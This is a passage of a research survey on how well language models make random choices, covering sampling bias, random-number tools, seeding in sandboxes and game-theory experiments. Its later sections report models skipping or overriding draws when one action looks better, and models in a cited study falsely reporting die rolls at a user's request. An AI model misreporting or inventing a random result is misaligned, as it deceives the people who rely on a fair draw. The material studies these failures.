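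The same thing happens when a model makes several choices in one answer. Yang and Zhang asked for two digits, each with a 49% chance of being 1. The first was almost always 0 and the second almost always 1, so the average was about right but the sequence was predictable. When they asked for ten digits with a 15% chance each, most models nearly always included exactly one 1. A fair sampler would produce three or more 1s in about 18% of lists. Tests that only count totals would miss this kind of failure.

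Much of the bias in models' random choices comes from post-training, in which developers train a base model, built only to predict text, to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues compared the probabilities that base and post-trained models give to the ten digits. The post-trained Qwen3-8B gave 66% to one digit and 31% to another, while its base model gave every digit between 5% and 14%.

Jang and colleagues measured the error of OLMo-2, an openly documented model, at successive stages of its training. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after the first stage of post-training and 0.44 after the last. Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with a single right answer. That may contribute, but it can't be the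 whole cause, because Jang and colleagues also found a large gap in a Mistral model whose post-training relied on imitating example answers. Using a base model instead wouldn't be a good solution, because the base models also failed on the more complicated distributions and are much worse at following an agent's instructions.

### A random number in the prompt

In the second condition, Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 at the start of the prompt and asked the model to use it. The model then only has to apply a rule that maps the number to a choice, as Qwen3-32B did with the seven colours. Qwen3-32B also closely matched unequal probabilities of 0.2 for left, 0.4 for right, 0.3 for up and 0.1 for down.

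Harder conversions work too. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.02501 (rounded here) and asked for a value from a normal distribution with mean −23 and standard deviation 1. The model used a standard method called inverse transform sampling:

1. It looked for the point z on the standard bell curve that has 0.02501 of the probability below it.
2. It started from −1.96, a value familiar from statistics textbooks, which has almost exactly 0.025 below it.
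3. It divided the small remaining difference by the height of the curve at that point, which moved z up by about 0.0002, to −1.9598.
4. It scaled and shifted the result: −23 + 1 × (−1.9598) = −24.9598.

The answer is correct to four decimal places. Smaller models can't do this reliably, as the goodness-of-fit tests for the Qwen3 family show:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | p-value, digits 0 to 9 | p-value, normal distribution |
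|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻²³² |
| 1.7 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 | 0.23 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Models with at least 4 billion parameters pass the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion pass it for the normal distribution. The four values of 0.23 are probably not identical by chance. The numbers in the published examples are the first two that Python's generator produces from seed 42, so each model may well have received the same sequence and converted it into the same digits.

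Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model followed every draw, because they check only the overall distribution. A model that used 1 − u instead of the supplied number u would pass just as easily. A model that occasionally substituted its own choice would also pass if the substitutions were rare or balanced each other out. To check for overrides, a researcher has to fix the mapping rule in advance and compare each answer with its draw.

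Models of moderate size can convert a random number into an answer, but they can't produce the number. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow a similar procedure and make up the number itself. For the 70/30 target, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, all below 0.7, so the rule picks the likelier answer every time. When GPT-4o stated the probabilities and ordinary software made the draws, the average error across five targets fell to about 0.03, no more than chance would produce in 200 draws.

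Models can work through a pseudorandom generator's algorithm in their reasoning. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B computed the right digit 97.5% of the time. But computing one digit takes a lot of text, and each call needs a different seed. When Gu and colleagues had the models choose their own seeds, they kept picking the same few.

### Random text that the model writes itself

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) makes the best case for doing without a tool. It prompts the model to write a random string of characters and compute its choice from that string. If the model writes "K7mP", the standard character codes are 75, 55, 109 and 80. Their sum is 319, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the model picks server D, counting from zero. The randomness still comes from token sampling, but it builds up over many characters. If each code is odd with probability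 0.7, and the characters are independent, the probability that the sum of 16 codes is odd is within a millionth of 1/2. With this method, DeepSeek-R1 simulated a coin with a 30% chance of heads about as accurately as a pseudorandom generator. The method also broke even on average at rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs designed to exploit patterns.

But the characters aren't independent from one call to the next. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and that Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In their method, the model writes two strings of 16 characters, shuffles each, and compares them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string has the higher character code and 0 otherwise, then reads the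 16 digits as a binary number and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however uneven the distribution, so the only bias comes from ties, which count as 0. This method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at C 64% of the time without help, 38% with String Seed of Thought and 25% with the two-string method.

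Strings from an ordinary program still worked better for every model that Guo and colleagues tested. With Claude Opus 4.6, using these strings reduced the largest gap between the actual and intended cumulative probabilities from 0.137 to 0.055. Models also make mistakes in the arithmetic. Opus 4.6 got the character comparisons entirely right in only 69% to 84% of runs, depending on the target distribution. A model could also write a string that leads to the action it prefers. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for security or where money is directly at stake, because an adversary may be able to predict the strings. That rules it out for the patrol agent. It makes more sense for uses such as a simulation or a quiz, where a roughly correct spread is enough, though a tool is simpler even there if the model can call one.

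### Code in a sandbox

In the third condition, Gu and colleagues told Gemini models that they could write and run code. The models wrote nearly the same short program each time, calling Python's standard function for random integers and typically setting no seed. This would work on an ordinary computer, because Python by default seeds its generator from the operating system's source of randomness. In the sandbox, each run started afresh, and separate runs returned the same values. The likely cause is the fixed seed mentioned earlier, although a sandbox that restarts from a saved copy of its memory could have the same effect.

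This fault is hard to notice from a single run because the code looks correct and the answer is a plausible digit. But if a patrol agent's generator restarted in the same state for every request, the agent would inspect the same server every time, and an attacker who saw one inspection could safely attack any of the other three. A developer can catch the problem by running the same code a few dozen times and comparing the results.

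Gu and colleagues then added an instruction to seed the generator differently on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently added the seeding line, and its samples became reliable. The Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left the line out, which made their results worse to different degrees. Even with the instruction, some numbers could come up too often when many calls ran at almost the same moment. Seeding from the clock also lets anyone who can work out the exact time of a call compute the result.

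Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right distributions when users of their web interfaces explicitly asked for code, but the paper doesn't show the data. The contrast with the Gemini results suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how a provider sets up its sandbox. A better sandbox wouldn't fix another problem Yang and Zhang raise, which is that a model doing a complicated task may not identify a step that calls for a random choice, and so may not write code for it.

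Gu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls. The host would keep one generator running instead of starting a new one for every decision, and each request would get the next number in its sequence. The model wouldn't have to write code or remember a seed, and simultaneous requests would get different numbers as long as they shared a generator. The operating system's generator already keeps its state, so a tool that calls it gives the same benefit.

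## An experiment that gave six models a random-number tool

Gu and colleagues proposed a sampler that a model could call for each decision, but they didn't test one. Foster gave six models a random-number tool and recorded whether they called it, what number it returned and what they then chose. In one task, the prompt stated the probabilities, and all six models matched them closely with the tool. The other task was a game in which the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, and only Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed close to the right ones throughout.

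### The models and the tool

Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have openly available weights, so Foster could run them on local hardware. Foster reached the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, through their makers' interfaces. These three are cheaper models for routine work, although Foster calls them frontier models. Haiku is for high-volume tasks such as classification and routing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Luna is OpenAI's lower tier and weaker than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as Franzen reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). Flash is also relatively inexpensive but beats larger models on several benchmarks, according to Oberoi in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026).

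Foster started a new conversation for each decision. He wrote 12 versions of each prompt so that a habit, such as always picking the first option, would not be mistaken for randomness. The versions used three pairs of letters as names for the two actions, and Foster swapped both which letter named which action and the order in which the letters appeared. Each open model answered each version 40 times, for 480 answers per decision problem, and each commercial model answered each version 10 times, for 120.

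The tool takes no input and returns a number that the host computes from a stored seed. In the control condition, the models reasoned about the same prompt without the paragraph that offers the tool. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the offer and the number.

The open models had to request a draw by ending a message with a fixed line of text, which caused trouble for Nemotron. In its first run, only 85.5% of 3,024 decisions were valid. Most of the invalid ones ran out of space or ended with a draw request in bold or other formatting that the host didn't recognise. Foster doubled the space, made the host accept formatted requests, and restarted the run. In the new run, the host would have ignored 868 of Nemotron's 12,541 requests under the old rule.

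### When the prompt states the probabilities

In this task, the model has to choose a named letter with probability π and the other letter with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π: 1/2, four smaller values (1/3, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/100), and one minus each of those four. Without the tool, when π was not 1/2, the models' reasoning nearly always led them to choose the more likely letter. In those cases, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter, Luna chose it 6 times in 960, and Nemotron chose it 46 times in 3,840.

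Foster scored each model by the average gap between the actual and stated percentages over the nine values. A model that always chose the likelier letter would have a gap of 1, 10, 25 or 33.3 percentage points at each unequal value, and an average gap of at least 15.4. The six models scored between 15.5 and 18.7.

Foster also searched the models' reasoning for certain phrases. 88% of Nemotron's replies included a statement that it couldn't produce a random outcome, and 64.5% of Gemma 4's described the result of an imaginary draw. The search counts these phrases whether or not they affected the model's choice. But Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter, so if it followed its imaginary draws, they weren't fair.

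Qwen3.8 did better when it had to answer without reasoning first. Its average error was 9.1 points at a temperature of 1, compared with 18.4 after reasoning. The error was 9.5 points at a temperature of 1.25, and at 1.5 about 15% of its answers were invalid.

When Foster also showed the models their earlier choices, the sequences became too regular, as in Gu and colleagues' tests. Over ten decisions at π = 1/2, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. At π = 1/3, the named letter appeared exactly three times in 44 of the 48 sequences, whereas fair draws would produce that count in about 12. Haiku, Luna and Gemini alternated at π = 1/2, but when the probabilities were unequal, they still chose the more likely letter at least 97% of the time.

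With the tool, the errors fell to about the level of chance:

| Model | Average error without the tool (points) | Average error with the tool | Error of a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Nemotron | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.26 |

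The last column is above zero because even a perfect sampler rarely hits the stated percentage exactly. With 120 answers at π = 1/2, it misses by 3.6 percentage points on average. Foster simulated 200,000 such samples to get the figures in the table. The open models gave four times as many answers, which halves the expected error.

The models also chose the less likely letter about as often as they should have. Haiku, Luna and Gemini chose it 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 each, against an expected 166. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron chose it 663, 667 and 667 times in 3,840 each, against an expected 666.

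All six models used the tool without being told to. Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Gemma 4 drew a random number in every decision, Qwen3.8 in 4,306 of 4,320, and Nemotron in 4,300 of 4,320. They evidently used the tool because the prompt gave them probabilities that they could not produce without it.

### Whether the models obeyed the draw

A model can get the totals right without following each draw, so Foster compared every number with the answer that came after it. The obvious rule is to choose the named letter if the draw is below π. Choosing it if the draw is 1 − π or more gives the same probability, and Foster accepted either rule.

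| Model | Decisions with a draw | Answer fits "below π" | Answer fits only the mirror rule | Answer fits neither rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,080 | 1,076 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1,080 | 1,075 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,080 | 1,066 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | 4,320 | 4,088 | 232 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 4,306 | 4,232 | 66 | 8 |
| Nemotron | 4,300 | 4,229 | 71 | 0 |

Only eight of more than 16,000 answers fit neither rule, and all eight came from Qwen3.8. Some of them may still have followed a draw. When a model drew more than once, Foster classified the decision by the first number, but the model may have used a later one.

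But the test is lenient because it accepts either rule after the fact. Suppose π is 1/4. On a draw of 0.10, the usual rule gives the named letter and the mirror rule gives the other, so either answer passes. The same is true of a draw of 0.90. The two rules agree only for draws from 0.25 up to 0.75, where both give the other letter, which is the more likely one. A model can therefore fail the test only by choosing the less likely letter on a draw in that range.

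The test can't detect a model that draws 0.10, which calls for the less likely letter under the rule, but gives the more likely one instead. Without the tool, all six models favored the more likely letter. A model that made a draw every time, ignored it and always gave the more likely letter would pass the test perfectly. When π = 1/2, any answer passes.

The counts for the single rule "below π" are more informative. A model that ignored its draws and always gave the likelier letter would break that rule in about 17% of decisions at unequal values of π. If every model meant to use this rule throughout, any answer that breaks it is an override, and Haiku overrode 0.4% of its draws, Luna 0.5%, Gemini 1.3%, and Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 1.7% each.

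Gemma 4's figure would be 5.4%, but 201 of its 232 exceptions occurred at π = 1/2, where a model could just as well give the lower half of the range to whichever letter comes first in the prompt as to the named letter. At the other values, Gemma 4 had 31 exceptions in 3,840 decisions, or 0.8%. Overrides were therefore probably rare for all six models, but some of the answers that fit only the mirror rule could be overrides. Foster would have needed each model to state its mapping rule before it drew to rule that out.

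Gemma 4 and Nemotron may have chosen their rule after receiving the number. The software that formats their conversations removes earlier reasoning when a new message arrives, so after a draw they had the number and their own earlier visible text, but not a rule they had worked out only in their reasoning. Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Qwen3.8 kept their earlier reasoning.

Second draws were rare in both tasks. Qwen3.8 made more than one draw in 30 of its 12,960 decisions and Nemotron in 17, one of which included a third draw. The other four models never drew a second number. When the prompt states the probabilities, this shows little about whether a model would redraw to get a different letter, because only the game gives it a reason to favor one.

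### A game in which the model chooses the probabilities

Foster took the game from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), which reports laboratory experiments with games that people play only once. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. In Foster's version, each prize is a multiple of a base amount u:

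| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets ku, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, and the base amount u is $10, $100 or $1,000. With k = 8 and u = $100, Row gets $800 when Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Every model played both roles, and Foster pooled the results across the three base amounts.

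Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column's expected payoffs are

Left: pu + (1 − p)2u = (2 − p)u
Right: p(2u) + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u

Column randomises in equilibrium only if the two payoffs are equal, which happens when p = 1/2. The multiplier k doesn't appear in either payoff, so Row should play Top half the time no matter how large the prize for Top is.

Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoffs are

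Top: q(ku) + (1 − q)u = (1 + (k − 1)q)u
Bottom: qu + (1 − q)2u = (2 − q)u

These are equal when kq = 1, so q = 1/k. Column should play Left with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 as k rises. A larger prize for Row changes only Column's equilibrium probabilities.

Row can easily end up with less by always trying for the large prize. At k = 8 and u = $100, Row's expected payoff in equilibrium is $187.50. If Row always plays Top and Column knows this, Column always plays Right and Row gets $100.

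Without the tool, the models made this mistake. At k = 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their answers, close to the 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects who did. At k = 2, each model played Top in about half of its answers overall, but only because Foster had varied the order of the actions. Gemma 4, for example, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 answers it gave as Row.

The models could often calculate the equilibrium probabilities. Of the 68 replies Foster read in full, all 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so correctly before settling on one action. When playing as Column, the models often chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability. They made the same error in the task with stated probabilities, where they chose the letter with a 75% target every time.

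Gemini sometimes identified the experiment. At k = 4 and u = $100, 42% of its replies as Row mentioned Goeree or Holt, but it still didn't play the equilibrium.

### Models that stopped drawing

A model with a tool can fail in this game by not drawing, by drawing for the wrong probabilities or by overriding the draw. Foster's data show the first failure most clearly:

| Decisions with a draw | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
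|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 87% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 98% | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 96% | 68% | 56% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8 combined. As Row, it kept playing Top almost every time. Its average distance from the equilibrium percentages rose slightly with the tool, from 18.45 to 19.14 points.

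Foster concludes that some models decline the tool as their own prize rises. That describes Row, but Column's prizes don't depend on k, and some models stopped drawing as Column too. Gemma 4 went from 1,410 draws in 1,440 decisions at k = 2 to 43 at k = 8, and Gemini from 360 in 360 to 135. A more general explanation is that models draw when their reasoning favours neither action. The two actions are symmetric at k = 2, but once the payoffs are lopsided, a model can produce an argument for one action and may then treat a random number as unnecessary.

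The next table shows what the models chose when they had the tool.

| Model | Row plays Top, k = 4 | Row plays Top, k = 8 | Column plays Left, k = 4 | Column plays Left, k = 8 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7% | 55.0% | 28.3% | 10.6% | 2.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.8% | 58.3% | 32.5% | 15.6% | 4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.7% | 78.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 12.04 |
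| Gemma 4 | 96.3% | 99.0% | 9.9% | 9.0% | 19.14 |
| Qwen3.8 | 64.8% | 73.7% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 8.46 |
| Nemotron | 52.6% | 52.8% | 33.0% | 30.6% | 5.43 |

The average error also includes k = 2, where every model with the tool was within three points of the target. A player that followed the equilibrium perfectly would still have an average error of about 1.9 points with the commercial models' sample size and 1.0 with the open models'. Chance could explain the difference between Haiku's choices and equilibrium in all four columns.

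Skipped draws seem to account for most of Qwen3.8's errors. As Row at k = 4, it drew in 950 of 1,440 decisions and chose Bottom about 507 times. Without the tool, it had almost always chosen Top. If it also chose Top whenever it didn't draw, then all the Bottom choices came from decisions with a draw, and Bottom's share of those decisions was 53%. The same calculation gives 48% for k = 8, so Qwen3.8 would have used roughly the right probability whenever it drew. Luna's figures are 55% and 52%, so its excess of Top could also come from skipped draws. These estimates are rough, since whether a model draws may depend on which action it was already likely to choose.

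### Drawing for the wrong probabilities

Nemotron kept drawing, and as Row it came close to an even split. As Column at k = 8, it should have played Left 12.5% of the time but played it 30.6% of the time. It drew in 94% of these decisions, so skipped draws can't explain much of the excess. A mixture of plans would produce a similar figure. For example, Nemotron would play Left about 31% of the time if it used a fair coin in half of its decisions and the correct probability of 1/8 in the rest.

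Gemini's choices as Column are harder to interpret. At k = 4 and k = 8 it made 422 draws in 720 decisions, and it played Left only 14 times. If it had used the equilibrium probabilities for those draws, it would have played Left about 89 times. Perhaps it used a much smaller probability of Left and followed the draws, or perhaps it played Right even when the draw indicated Left.

The answers alone can't show whether a model followed its draw. If Gemini drew 0.05 and then played Right, it overrode the draw under the rule "Left if below 0.125" but followed it under "Left if below 0.02". Foster's tool doesn't take probabilities as input, and the prompt doesn't require the model to state a rule. When the prompt gives the probabilities, an observer can at least guess the rule. In the game, however, a low share of Left plays could come from a bad plan or from a good plan that the model abandoned.

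The game provides some evidence about re-rolling, because a Row player attracted to the large prize could have asked for another number whenever the first one called for Bottom. But models almost never made extra draws in the game either. Those that favoured one action mostly didn't draw at all.

These failures need different remedies. The host can reject any answer given without a draw, which would have changed most of Gemma 4's decisions. That wouldn't have helped Nemotron as Column, because it was already drawing. Foster suggests prescribing the probabilities when the developer knows them and auditing the model's choices when the developer doesn't. Neither measure stops a model from overriding the draw. To prevent that, the host has to apply the mapping rule itself.

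### What an opponent could gain

Foster estimated how much an opponent could earn by studying a model's habits. For each version of the prompt, Foster split the model's answers in half, found the opponent's best single action against one half, and calculated what that action would earn against the other. The table shows the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. It also shows how often two copies of a model chose the same action when both played Row at k = 8 and received the same prompt.

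| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Copies agree without the tool | Copies agree with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 95% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 98% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 99% | 61% |
| Nemotron | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% | 50% |

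The tool reduced the opponent's gain against every model. The remaining gains against Haiku and Luna could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove that nobody could exploit these models. The opponent could learn from only five of the ten answers to each prompt. Foster's upper bound for an opponent who knows the exact probabilities is 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

An opponent could gain more from Nemotron than from Gemma 4, even though Nemotron's average error was less than a third as large. Nemotron's worst error is at k = 8, where it plays Left 30.6% of the time as Column. An opponent who always plays Top then earns 0.306 × 8u + 0.694 × u, or about 3.14u, which is 68% more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875u. If Gemma 4 always plays Top as Row, Column can earn 2u instead of 1.5u, a gain of 33%. An auditor should therefore calculate how much an opponent could gain from each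 error, since ranking models by their average gap from the target can put them in the wrong order.

The figures for agreement matter to a developer who runs many copies of one model. If the copies play Top independently with probability 1/2, two of them agree half the time. Haiku, Luna and Nemotron came close to this when they had the tool. An opponent who had watched one copy of Gemma 4 play Top could expect the next copy to do the same. Two copies playing as Column should agree more often, because the equilibrium probabilities are unequal. At k = 8 they are 1/8 and 7/8, which gives an agreement rate of (1/8)² + (7/8)², or 78%, but Gemini's copies agreed 99% of the time.

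Foster's prompt describes a single decision against a stranger the model will never meet again. As in the server game, picking one action doesn't lower the model's expected payoff in a single decision if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, so a model that does this isn't necessarily making a mistake in the situation described. The loss comes when a developer uses the model repeatedly and opponents learn what it does. Foster didn't test whether the models would draw more often if the prompt explained this.

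The prizes in the experiment were also imaginary, and multiplying them by ten changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 points. Each decision was short, and the conversation contained only the task, whereas an agent partway through a long assignment may already have written several pages arguing for one option.

### Larger models with an optional die

Foster didn't test the largest models. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, ran related experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as well as Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one of them, the model plays a small magnet that can point up or down and has four neighbours. A standard formula from physics gives the probability of pointing up as

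1 / (1 + exp(−2h/T)),

where T is the temperature of the magnet (not the model's sampling temperature) and h is the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down. If three neighbours point up and one points down, h is 2, and at T = 4 the probability is 0.73. The prompt gave T and the neighbours' directions but not the formula. Without a random source, all four models gave the likelier direction at every temperature. With a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1, their choices matched the formula. Larger models can therefore have the same trouble producing randomness, and the same tool fixes it.

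Wang also gave the models a die that they could choose to use. The model sends the die a weight for each option, and the die picks one option at random according to those weights. In this task, each agent has one of three roles and six neighbours, and every neighbour with the same role counts as a conflict. The goal is for nobody to have a conflict. Wang tested agents that had one conflict and would have two or three if they switched roles. Staying avoids more conflicts for the moment, but if every agent in this position stays, the group can get stuck, and an occasional random switch lets it escape.

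Opus 5.5 used the die to leave this position in 21 of 96 tries, and GPT-6.2 Astra in none of 496. When asked separately for its reasons, Opus said that its neighbour was in the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. Wang then ran groups of 81 agents. The two Opus groups removed every conflict, after 22 and 34 rounds, while an Astra group still had 17 after 40.

Astra did use the die in another task, where agents moving in opposite directions along three lanes have to get past each other. It rolled in about half or more of its head-on encounters and almost never when the way was clear. Much like Foster's models, Astra used chance when no move was clearly better and ignored it when one move looked best, even where a random choice would have helped the group.

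It is easier to check whether a model obeyed Wang's die than Foster's tool. The model has to send its weights before the draw, and the die returns an option instead of a number, so the model can't decide afterwards which option a number stands for. If the host stores the weights, the result and the final answer, a reader can spot an override by comparing the result with the answer. The same record for Gemini as Column would have shown whether it played Left so rarely because of the weights it set or because it overrode the draws.

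## Re-rolling, ignoring and inventing draws when one result is preferred

In most of the experiments so far, the models had no reason to care which number came up. Foster's game gave them a reason, and some models stopped asking for numbers, though almost none asked for a second number. An agent that prefers one result can also report a different number from the one it received, or invent a draw. The user may also prefer one result and ask the agent to cheat.

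### A random horse that the model may ignore

In an old Chinese story, the general Tian Ji wins a series of horse races by running his slowest horse against his opponent's fastest. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025; not the Yang who co-wrote *Failure to Mix*) turns the story into a game for two language models. Each model has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both models simultaneously pick an unused horse. The faster horse earns a point, equal horses earn half a point each, and the higher total wins the tournament.

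Before each round, the host draws one of the model's remaining horses at random and privately suggests it to the model, which may run that horse or any other. The model doesn't have to produce a random number or call a tool, so Yang can test whether it will randomise separately from whether it can. The model can't re-roll, because the host makes only one suggestion per round. The model never adopted a rule that tied its choice to the draw, so ignoring the suggestion isn't an override.

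If the opponent orders its horses at random, the model averages half the points whatever order it chooses. Each of its horses is equally likely to meet each of the opponent's. A horse of speed s beats s − 1 of its seven possible rivals and ties with one, so it earns (s − 1)/7 + 1/14 points on average. Over the seven horses this adds up to 3.5. Random play also averages only half the points against a predictable opponent. If the opponent always runs its horses from fastest to slowest, a model can win 6–1 by running its slowest horse first and then the others from fastest to slowest.

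Yang tested two models he classed as weak (Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini) and three he classed as strong (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off). One prompt told the story and encouraged clever strategies, a second gave only the rules, and a third added that choosing uniformly at random is the Nash equilibrium. Under each prompt, every model played ten tournaments against every other model and against a copy of itself.

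Yang used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same choices, to measure how closely a model followed the suggestions. The first hypothesis is that the model randomises its choices, taking the suggestion 60% of the time and otherwise picking at random from all the remaining horses. The second is that its choices are unrelated to the suggestions. With n horses left, a choice that matches the suggestion adds ln(0.6n + 0.4) to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, and any other choice adds ln 0.4, or about −0.92. A model that always took the suggestion would score 6.4 per tournament, while one that ignored the suggestions would match some by chance and average about −2.6.

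The 40% figure is a generous assumption. In the first round, a model counts as randomising if it takes the suggested horse more than about three times in eight, so it could selectively reject suggestions and still score well. If it never opened with its fastest horse but accepted any other, it would follow six first-round suggestions out of seven, and an opponent who noticed could safely open with a horse of speed 6. A model that randomised in some other way would also score low, so a low score does not prove that a model was predictable, although Yang treats it as proof.

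Doubao scored low under all three prompts and kept using its fastest horse early. The strong models followed the suggestions most closely when the prompt told them about the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. Against weak opponents, they dropped the suggestions and exploited the opponent's habits. With the story prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then suspected that the best strategy was more complicated.

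Ignoring the draw was often the right decision, since a model that can predict its opponent gives up points by playing at random. The models that followed the suggestions after reading about the equilibrium may just have been taking the prompt's advice. The sample is also small. If two equally good players finish ten tournaments without a tie, the result is 7–3 or more lopsided about a third of the time, so the score of any one pairing is weak evidence that one model is better. Overall, as in Foster's results, models tended to leave a random number unused once they had an argument for a particular action.

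### False reports at a user's request

In the horse race, the models had a preference of their own. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the user has one. It used a standard test of honesty in which a person sees a die roll, reports it, and earns one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Each person saw and reported ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

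In the first two studies, people could hand the reporting to a simple program, not a language model. How many of them stayed honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

| How the person made the reports | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
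| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", but someone using the dial could get the same false reports without describing them. Similarly, a user who tells an agent to get a good result from a lottery could get a false report without asking for one.

For the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. Language models and 975 other people carried them out, and the people earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. The writers classed about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating. When writers asked for honesty, both models and people nearly always reported the true rolls. When writers asked for the maximum, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. About half of the human agents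 refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which underreporting income took money from the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating, still well above the rate for people.

They also added warnings to the models' prompts. The most effective was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually reported honestly after any of the warnings, but the other three models usually kept cheating unless they got this one in this position. The same warning was less effective in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, which is where a developer would normally put such a rule.

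In all of these cases, the models misreported the roll to obey a user. They had nothing to gain from a six and could not roll again. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. The problem matters most when other people depend on the draw. If an agent draws lots to decide who works on a holiday, and its user is one of the candidates, the others can't rely on a number they get only from the agent.

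People also cheat more when nobody can check the roll. Köbis and colleagues showed the rolls on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest. In 2013, Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi reported an experiment in which people rolled a die in private. The researchers estimated that 39% were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the rest seem to have lied without claiming the highest payoff.

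In 2011, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues tested something closer to re-rolling. Some participants rolled several times in private, knowing that only the first roll counted. Their reports looked much as if they had picked the highest of three rolls. The highest of three fair rolls is a 6 about 42% of the time and averages almost 5, compared with 17% and 3.5 for a single roll. Participants who rolled only once lied less. An extra roll apparently makes a false report easier to justify, because the person did see the number. This is a reason not to offer an agent spare draws, although nobody in these studies ran the same comparison on a language model.

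### Draws that never happened

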